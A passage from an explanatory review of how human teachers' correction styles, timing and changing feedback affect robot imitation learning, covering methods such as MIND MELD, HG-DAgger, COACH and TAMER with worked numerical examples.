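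If MIND MELD works by correcting style, it should help most with teachers whose labels are furthest off. This was true for timing, where its advantage over ordinary DAgger was greater the later a teacher tended to respond (r = .36, p = .017), though this correlation explains only about 13% of the variation. The embeddings also correlated with both dimensions of style, at just under 0.5 each.

The study does not show how much of the gain came from adjusting labels for each teacher individually. Schrum and colleagues compared MIND MELD with ordinary DAgger and with cloning, but not with a system that adjusts everyone's labels in the same way. If most people respond late to a car they cannot control, shifting everyone's labels by the same amount might achieve much of the improvement.

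MIND MELD also needs known best labels for the calibration drives, and those drives must resemble the task the person will later teach. The planning program treats the shortest safe route as the best, so a teacher who prefers the scenic route would look like one who steers badly, and the system might remove that preference when it corrects their labels. Participants were mostly students, averaged about 22 years old, and taught a single driving task with one control. The method also assumes that a teacher's style stays the same.

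The later *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) trained a network to estimate a teacher's style during teaching, without knowing the best labels. The robot used the estimate to coach the teacher, which improved people's teaching on two dimensions of style (p < .001). The learners also did better on new tasks, although the evidence is weaker (p = .045).

### When a person takes over late

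A teacher who takes control can feel the effect of their own steering, and the recording pairs each action with the state in which they took it. But taking over late still causes harm, because the recording then contains no example of how to correct the error early. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the expert takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

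In a test with a simulated humanoid robot and a program as the expert, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert took over early, 3,714 when it took over after a moderate delay and 3,343 after a long one. The amount of data was the same in each case.

Moving the labels back cannot fix this, because the early corrections do not exist. Zhu and colleagues instead ask experts to grade each takeover on a four-point scale, where 1 means the learner had made only a minor mistake and 4 means it was too late to prevent the crash. A program uses the grades to estimate which actions before the takeover were risky, and the policy learns to avoid them.

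With human experts on a simulated motorway, 34% of drives under this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% under HG-DAgger, and the car travelled almost twice as far. Replacing the grades with a rough guess at each delay raised that share from 34% to 58%. At a simulated junction the benefit was much smaller, and the policy completed the turn about as often as the one trained with HG-DAgger.

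*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that displays the robot's planned motion in the real workspace, so the operator can take over before an expected error. This is especially useful for policies that predict several actions at once, because the robot may finish part of a bad motion before anyone sees where it is heading.

### Nudges, pace and quality

Some people take over completely, while others only nudge the robot. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, describe a nudge with a formula:

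a = (1 − α) × a_robot + α × a_person

The recorded correction is a = (1 − α)a_robot + αa_person, where a_robot is the action the robot would have taken, a_person is the action the person wants, and α is the correction strength, which is 1 for a full takeover. Suppose the person wants to steer 20 degrees left and has a strength of 0.3. If the robot was going straight, the recorded correction is 6 degrees left. If someone else had taught the robot to steer 10 degrees right, the recorded correction is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 degree right. The second correction is in the opposite direction from the one the person wants, even though their wish and style are the same in both cases.

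Pathak and Krishna studied how the way teachers correct a robot affects whether it can forget one of them. Their teachers were scripted, so they could rerun the training without that teacher and see what the robot would have learned. When the teachers took over fully, repeating the remaining teachers' training sessions in their original order produced almost the same robot as the rerun. When the teachers gave nudges of moderate strength, no method produced such a close match, because the remaining teachers' corrections still contained actions that the removed teacher had shaped.

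Pace is another personal habit. An operator who makes fine adjustments near a target moves the robot in small steps, and a policy trained on those steps learns to be slow. The method in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) keeps the operator's path but replaces their speed with the robot's usual step length. This makes sense if the operator was slow only because remote control is difficult, but not if they slowed down because the object was fragile, since the robot needs to learn to do the same.

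Even full takeovers can be poor examples. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations, as estimated by a trained reference policy. They also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as hints about what to try. The learner gets a bonus for the corrected actions but still learns from the task's own reward, so it can eventually do better than the teacher. Unlike plain cloning and DAgger, this method requires a reward.

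A method can also allow for imprecise labels. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats a correction as ruling out some actions and leaving a set of acceptable ones, which makes learning less sensitive to noisy feedback. This should help with a teacher who steers left by the wrong amount, but it is less likely to help with the late teacher in the table, whose label at the right bend could rule out the correct action.

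### How much of a correction is personal

Some patterns in corrections are shared across people. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm moving objects. Their model assumes that the robot's behaviour looks worse and worse to a person until they step in, and that they prefer their correction to what the robot was about to do.

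The timing of corrections was most useful for predicting when someone would step in, and the best predictions were off by about a second. The corrected movements were particularly useful for working out where the person wanted the object to go. A model that combined both did about as well with people whose corrections it had never seen as with people in its training data.

A shared model can learn a good deal from corrections without knowing who gave them, at least when everyone is supervising the same kind of task. But Wang and Fitzgerald did not test whether adding a personal embedding would improve the predictions. In the chess studies, training a whole model on one player's games helped only when there were thousands of games. MIND MELD has just a few calibration drives per teacher, which is a good reason to adjust only the embedding.

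## Teachers who change their feedback as the learner changes

MIND MELD estimates a teacher's style from calibration drives before teaching begins, and uses that estimate in every later round. But the teacher's feedback can change over those rounds, because the car may go from crashing repeatedly to driving well and because the teacher gains practice.

### Goal, standard and expression

A teacher's goal is what they ultimately want the learner to do. Their standard is what they judge its behaviour against. Their expression is how they turn that judgement into a movement of the steering wheel, a rating or a word. Each can change while the other two stay the same.

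| What changes | Example | What the old feedback is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The teacher used to want the fastest route and now wants the scenic one | Learning to steer, but not which way to turn at junctions |
| Standard | The teacher used to praise the car for staying in its lane and now takes this for granted | Learning that staying in the lane is better than leaving it |
| Expression | The teacher used to turn the wheel too far and has learned to turn it less | The direction of each correction, and its size after rescaling |

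A record of feedback often doesn't show why the feedback changed. Suppose a teacher stops pressing the button that praises a self-driving car for taking the coast road. The teacher may no longer want the car to go that way, may now expect it to, or may be tired of pressing the button. The car should look for another route only if the teacher's goal has changed.

Early and late feedback can also differ even when the teacher doesn't change. A car that drives better drifts less, so it needs smaller corrections. If the clone's input includes the car's distance from the centre of the lane, the clone can learn that small deviations need small corrections. Cloning becomes harder when a teacher responds differently to the same action in the same state.

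### Nine hundred old labels and a hundred new ones

Behavioural cloning treats every label as the right action for its state, regardless of when the teacher gave it. DAgger also ignores this timing, because it pools the labels from every round.

Imagine that a teacher corrected the car by 20 degrees on 900 visits to the same sort of bend. They then noticed that it turns more sharply than they had assumed, and corrected it by 10 degrees on the next 100 visits. With squared loss, the fitted correction is the mean:

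(900 × 20 + 100 × 10) / 1,000 = 19 degrees

The clone has moved only 1 degree towards what the teacher now does, and would need another 800 new labels to get halfway. A clone that is a classifier would give a 20-degree turn a probability of 0.9. If it always takes the most likely action, it will keep turning 20 degrees until the new labels outnumber the old ones.

Discarding the old labels gives the right answer, 10 degrees, but leaves only a tenth of the data. That can be a mistake if the labels are noisy and cover many situations. Suppose they cover 50 kinds of bend, with 18 old labels and 2 new ones for each, and a single label is typically 5 degrees off the angle the teacher intended.

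| Change in the teacher's correction | Typical error using all labels | Typical error using only new labels |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 10 degrees | 9.1 degrees | 3.5 degrees |
| From 20 to 18 degrees | 2.1 degrees | 3.5 degrees |

Discarding the old labels is better after the large change, but keeping them is better after the small one. A compromise is to keep them but give them less weight. In the example with 1,000 labels, counting each old label as a tenth of a new one gives a correction of 14.7 degrees, and counting it as a hundredth gives 10.8 degrees.

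How an engineer should treat the old labels also depends on what has changed. If the teacher now turns the wheel half as far to express the same correction, the engineer can keep all the old labels after halving them. If the teacher now prefers the scenic route, the old labels are wrong at some junctions but still correct in between. If the teacher's standard has risen and they now correct small errors they used to let pass, their old corrections are still right, but the engineer can no longer assume that they approve of the actions they left uncorrected.

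Praise and blame are even harder for behavioural cloning to use, because it has no input for them. A cook rated −5 for going left can't tell from the rating which of the other five actions it should have taken. In *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019) had to alter behavioural cloning before they could compare it with a method that learns from both demonstrations and ratings. Their version stores a number for every action in every state, adjusts these numbers to fit both kinds of data, and picks the action with the highest number.

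A cruder solution would be to clone only the actions that the teacher praised. But if the teacher stops praising what the learner already does reliably, those actions will gradually disappear from the new training data.

### One step by a virtual dog

Researchers already knew that people give less feedback as training goes on, but they could not tell whether this was because the learner had improved or because the trainers were tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two explanations in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

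In one experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each of the dog's moves, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and doing nothing, to praise and treats.

The researchers told each person that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two walks, but on the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers had programmed all three walks in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog.

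People gave these ratings for the first step of the third walk:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog trample the green squares treated the detour as progress, while most of the others treated it as a fault. Ratings of the bad dogs differed significantly from those of the alright and good dogs, which did not differ significantly from each other. Everyone had the same goal and rated the same step from the same square at the same point in the session, so the goal, the state and tiredness cannot explain the difference.

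However, each person saw only one kind of dog. The experiment shows that a learner's past affects how people judge it, but it did not follow any one teacher as a learner improved.

### Feedback as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of these values over all actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one in that state. The advantage is positive if an action is better than the learner's average in that state and negative if it is worse.

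Suppose a state has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner already acts well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed.

| What the learner usually does here | V | Feedback for the action worth 0 | Feedback for the action worth 5 | Feedback for the action worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Chooses at random | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

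The middle action earns +5 when a poor learner takes it and −5 when a good one does, although its value is the same. Feedback changed sign in the same way between the bad dogs and the good ones. In the last column, the best action earns +10 when it is a surprise and 0 once it is routine, which explains why praise tapers off.

People's feedback in the dog experiment did not fully match the advantage. A dog that had taken the detour twice and took it again was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was zero, but people gave it −18.3 on average. They may have been losing patience with a dog that kept ignoring them, or they may also have been comparing its route with the perfect one.

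Loftin and colleagues instead compare each action with the average result of choosing at random. In the example, this gives the middle action a score of zero whatever the learner usually does, so their model makes praise and blame for it equally likely. The model cannot represent a teacher who praises an action one week and criticises it the next.

### Why praise can undo what a robot has learned

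TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an earlier method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the rating a person would give each action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This works if people rate an action the same way throughout training, but it can fail when their praise tapers off.

Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 6 for staying put and 4 for moving forward, so the robot stays put. The teacher is used to this by now and gives only a mild +1. If the update moves the prediction halfway to the new rating, the prediction for staying put falls to 3.5. That is below the 4 predicted for moving forward, so the teacher's praise for staying put causes the robot to move forward.

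MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a pink ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for staying still, it moved forward.

Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to change the policy directly:

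Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The policy's parameters are θ, the feedback is f, and α sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, so a teacher can stop praising a good habit without weakening it.

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, which is called its advantage. In COACH, a person replaces the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the person's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

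People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the TurtleBot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. COACH therefore credited feedback to the action the robot had taken six decisions earlier and, less strongly, to the actions before that. For ordinary ratings of +1 and −1, the credit halved with roughly every half second further back in time. For a special rating of +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a long series of actions at once.

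With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. One of those two was going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH would use the feedback, so the test does not show how well COACH works for people without that knowledge.

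COACH also depends on the teacher judging the learner's current habits correctly. If the learner usually takes the worst action but the teacher thinks it usually takes the best, the teacher will criticise an action that falls between the two when they should praise it. If the teacher tires and stops giving feedback, the learner doesn't get worse, but it keeps its bad habits.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that COACH could start from a policy learned from demonstrations. The cloned policy would supply the basic skill, and the teacher would refine it with praise and blame.

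### Showing and doing

Demonstrations also depend on the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments, with 60 people each, that people perform a task differently when they want someone to learn from it.

In the first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid some of them for reaching the right goal and others according to how well a partner would do after watching them. Two of the goals had a route that made the destination clearer. People showing the task took that route in 1.82 of 3 attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

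The second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost people points. People who were just doing the task walked efficiently to the exit. People who were demonstrating it made detours over safe tiles of different colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, the demonstrators returned 1.38 times to a square they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

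Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the demonstrator favours routes that help an observer work out the goal. Suppose a cook heading for the pot normally goes left around a counter half the time and right the other half, while a cook heading for the sink goes left only 10% of the time. If both destinations are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees the cook go left will put the chance that the pot is the goal at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and one who sees the cook go right will put it at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. In the simplest version of the model, a cook who is showing the way to the pot chooses the routes in proportion to these chances, and so goes left 70% of the time instead of 50%.

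A program that inferred the rewards from people's routes was more accurate when they were showing the task than when they were doing it. Cloning gets no such benefit, because it copies the detours. A clone of the people who were showing the task would wander back and forth over the safe tiles even with no one there to learn from it. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can carry meaning in a demonstration, but a cloning program treats them only as more actions to predict.

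Once a learner knows the goal, the demonstrator has less reason to make it obvious. Over several rounds, a teacher may therefore move from exaggerated demonstrations to efficient ones. This would be a change in how they show the goal, and a clone trained on all the rounds would mix the two styles.

### Teachers who can see what the learner expects

A person demonstrating a task usually can't see what the robot has learned so far. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, gave robots a way to show this. When the teacher picks up an object to sort, the robot looks at the bin where it predicts the object will go, looking more quickly when it is more confident.

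In a test of the idea, 87 people taught an on-screen character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. In some versions, the character moved towards the bin it expected before the teacher's example went into the right one. The work also included a study with a real robot that used its gaze.

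When people saw the learner's guesses, they chose different examples and had a better idea of what the learner understood, and the learner became more accurate. The robot's gaze had stronger effects when people knew what it meant. Without an explanation, some thought the robot was just acknowledging them.

Seeing the learner's guesses helped simulated teachers in different ways, depending on what was wrong with the learner. If it had started with mistaken expectations, the teachers chose better examples. If it could not perceive a feature that the task depended on, no example could help, but the teachers could tell that they should stop. Without the guesses, they overestimated how much the learner had learned.

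This kind of adaptation is less of a problem for cloning than a change in the teacher's standard, because the teacher picks different objects but still puts each one in the right bin. It does change the mix of examples, which is a reason to keep the old data. If people skip what the learner already knows, a clone trained only on recent rounds will see few easy cases and may forget how to handle them.

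Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, an overview of five years of research, also argues that people teach better when they know what a robot has and hasn't understood. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) tries to measure the gap between what teachers think a robot has learned and what it has learned. Closing that gap should also help COACH, since teachers can only compare an action with the learner's usual behaviour if they know what that behaviour is.

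### Inferring how someone teaches

An alternative is for the robot to work out how a person teaches while learning what they want. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, do this by keeping a probability for every combination of a goal θ and a teaching strategy φ. After each of the person's actions u in a situation x, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

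b(θ, φ) ← b(θ, φ) × P(u | x, θ, φ), rescaled to add up to 1

One example is a robot that sorts screws into short and long ones. At each step, a person points to one short screw. Some people point to the longest screw that still counts as short, which is very informative, and others point to any short screw at random.

In a simplified version with eight screws, 1 to 8 centimetres long, the person points to the 4-centimetre screw three times in a row. If they always choose the longest short screw and the limit for "short" is 4 centimetres, this is certain to happen. If they choose a short screw at random, the probability is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, when the limit is 4, and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, when the limit is 8. The robot can therefore infer both the limit and the strategy from these three gestures.

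Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 users and found that this method made fewer sorting errors than assuming everyone used the same strategy. It still did better over time when 90% of users followed one strategy and the robot started by assuming an even split.

The method assumes that a person's strategy stays constant and does not depend on what the robot does. This assumption fails when teachers respond to a learner's progress. After a long stable period, the robot could assign such a high probability to one strategy that it would be slow to detect a change. If the odds favoured the old strategy by a million to one, the robot would need about 20 observations that each favour the new strategy by two to one before it rated the new strategy as more likely.

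Losey and O'Malley suggest adding a forgetting factor or a model of how strategies change. For example, the robot could take the square root of its odds on the current strategy before each update. If every observation favours that strategy by two to one, the odds settle at four to one, and two observations in the other direction are enough to reverse them. But a couple of odd gestures can easily mislead the robot, because it is never more than 80% sure.

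Forgetting does not show what has changed, either. If the person starts pointing to longer screws, they may have raised the limit or begun choosing their examples differently. The robot has to rely on assumptions about which is more likely, or ask the person.

### Coaching the teacher

Schrum (2023), in *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, criticises MIND MELD for correcting people's labels without telling them. The car improves, so teachers have no reason to think they are doing anything wrong, and their habits will cause trouble with the next robot that lacks such a system. Reciprocal MIND MELD is meant to improve the teacher instead.

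The method places each teacher's style on two axes, one for turning too far or not far enough and the other for correcting early or late. The robot's advice depends on how far the teacher is from an ideal teacher, compared with the 76 people who did the original calibration drives. It tells teachers in the best quarter that their feedback is good, and might tell someone in the next quarter that they are slightly over-correcting and should turn the wheel a bit less.

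During teaching, a network estimates the teacher's style from their latest corrections, their earlier styles and the advice they have already received, so they don't have to repeat the calibration drives after every piece of advice.

Schrum first checked whether advice could change a style. Twenty-seven people did the calibration drives four times. Between rounds, some received helpful advice, some received advice designed to make them worse, and some received none. On the map, people given helpful advice moved an average of 0.33 units closer to the ideal amount of steering, while those given harmful advice moved an average of 0.30 units away from it. Those given no advice hardly moved (0.01). The people who received helpful advice also came to trust the robot more.

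A few sentences of advice can change a teacher's style within a single session. Coaching can therefore cause a mismatch between old and new labels as well as solve one. If advice persuades a teacher to correct by 10 degrees instead of 20, DAgger's pool of training data will contain both kinds of correction. An engineer could put all the labels on the same scale by adjusting each one for the teacher's estimated style at the time they gave it.

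Coaching addresses only how teachers express their corrections. Like MIND MELD, it can also treat a teacher's preference as poor steering. Schrum leaves distinguishing preferences from poor teaching to future work.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, avoid choosing between keeping all the old data and discarding it. Their method is for devices that assist a person's movements, such as exoskeletons. The person tries a setting and says whether they prefer it to the previous one.

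The program uses one model to predict how a device setting will affect the person, such as how much energy they will use, and another to infer which of these outcomes the person prefers. As people get used to a device, their bodies respond differently to the same setting, so the first model gives more weight to recent trials and regularly re-estimates how quickly to discount older ones. The second model keeps every comparison at full weight, because a preference for using less energy remains valid even if a different setting now produces the same saving.

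Park and Collins tested this with 30 simulated users whose bodies adapted gradually, completing 95% of the change by the 200th trial, or after nearly seven hours of use at an assumed two minutes per trial. The method still worked, but the test did not include users whose goals or standards changed.

A similar division might work for people who teach a program to drive. The program would keep using their choices between finished drives, which reflect the goal, and regularly re-estimate how far they turn the wheel to express a given correction. If the goal changes, the old choices will mislead the program as the 900 old labels did.

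### Does a teacher's style stay the same?

MIND MELD treats a teacher's style as constant, though Schrum and colleagues expect styles to change over longer periods. Their study allowed for some change at the start by treating the first 4 of the 16 calibration drives as practice and excluding them.

If a teacher's feedback style changes, adjusting for the old one can be worse than making no adjustment. Suppose the system has learned to take 10 degrees off a teacher's corrections because they used to turn the wheel 20 degrees when 10 was enough. Once the teacher starts turning it 10 degrees, the system will reduce the correction to 0. If the system has learned to shift a late teacher's labels back by two steps and the teacher becomes punctual, it will place the labels two steps too early.

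There is some evidence that teachers' styles are stable over short periods. Schrum and colleagues found no sign that the order in which people taught the three learners affected the results, and people who received no advice barely changed over four rounds. But those rounds used recorded drives in which the car never improved, so they could not show how teachers respond to a learner that improves.

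A long-term study would need to follow the same teachers for weeks and measure goal, standard and expression separately. Repeating the recorded drives at intervals would show whether the teachers' corrections were changing, because the car's behaviour and the best labels would be the same each time. Researchers could detect a change in goal by asking teachers to choose between pairs of finished drives. They could detect a change in standard by having teachers rate the same short clip every week, while telling them it shows the learner's latest attempt. Asking teachers what they think the car can now do would show whether their ratings follow its real progress or a mistaken impression of it.

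The researchers would also need to record how often people give feedback and how much they trust the robot. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible Personalisation* that feedback can be contradictory and can change over time, and say it is unclear whether people stay engaged. They also cite a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions. A teacher who trusts the car may correct it less often even if their goal and standard have not changed.

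Finally, some of the teachers should work with a car that does not improve. If their feedback changes as much as everyone else's, the cause is probably practice or fatigue. If only the other teachers' feedback changes, they are probably responding to the car's improvement.
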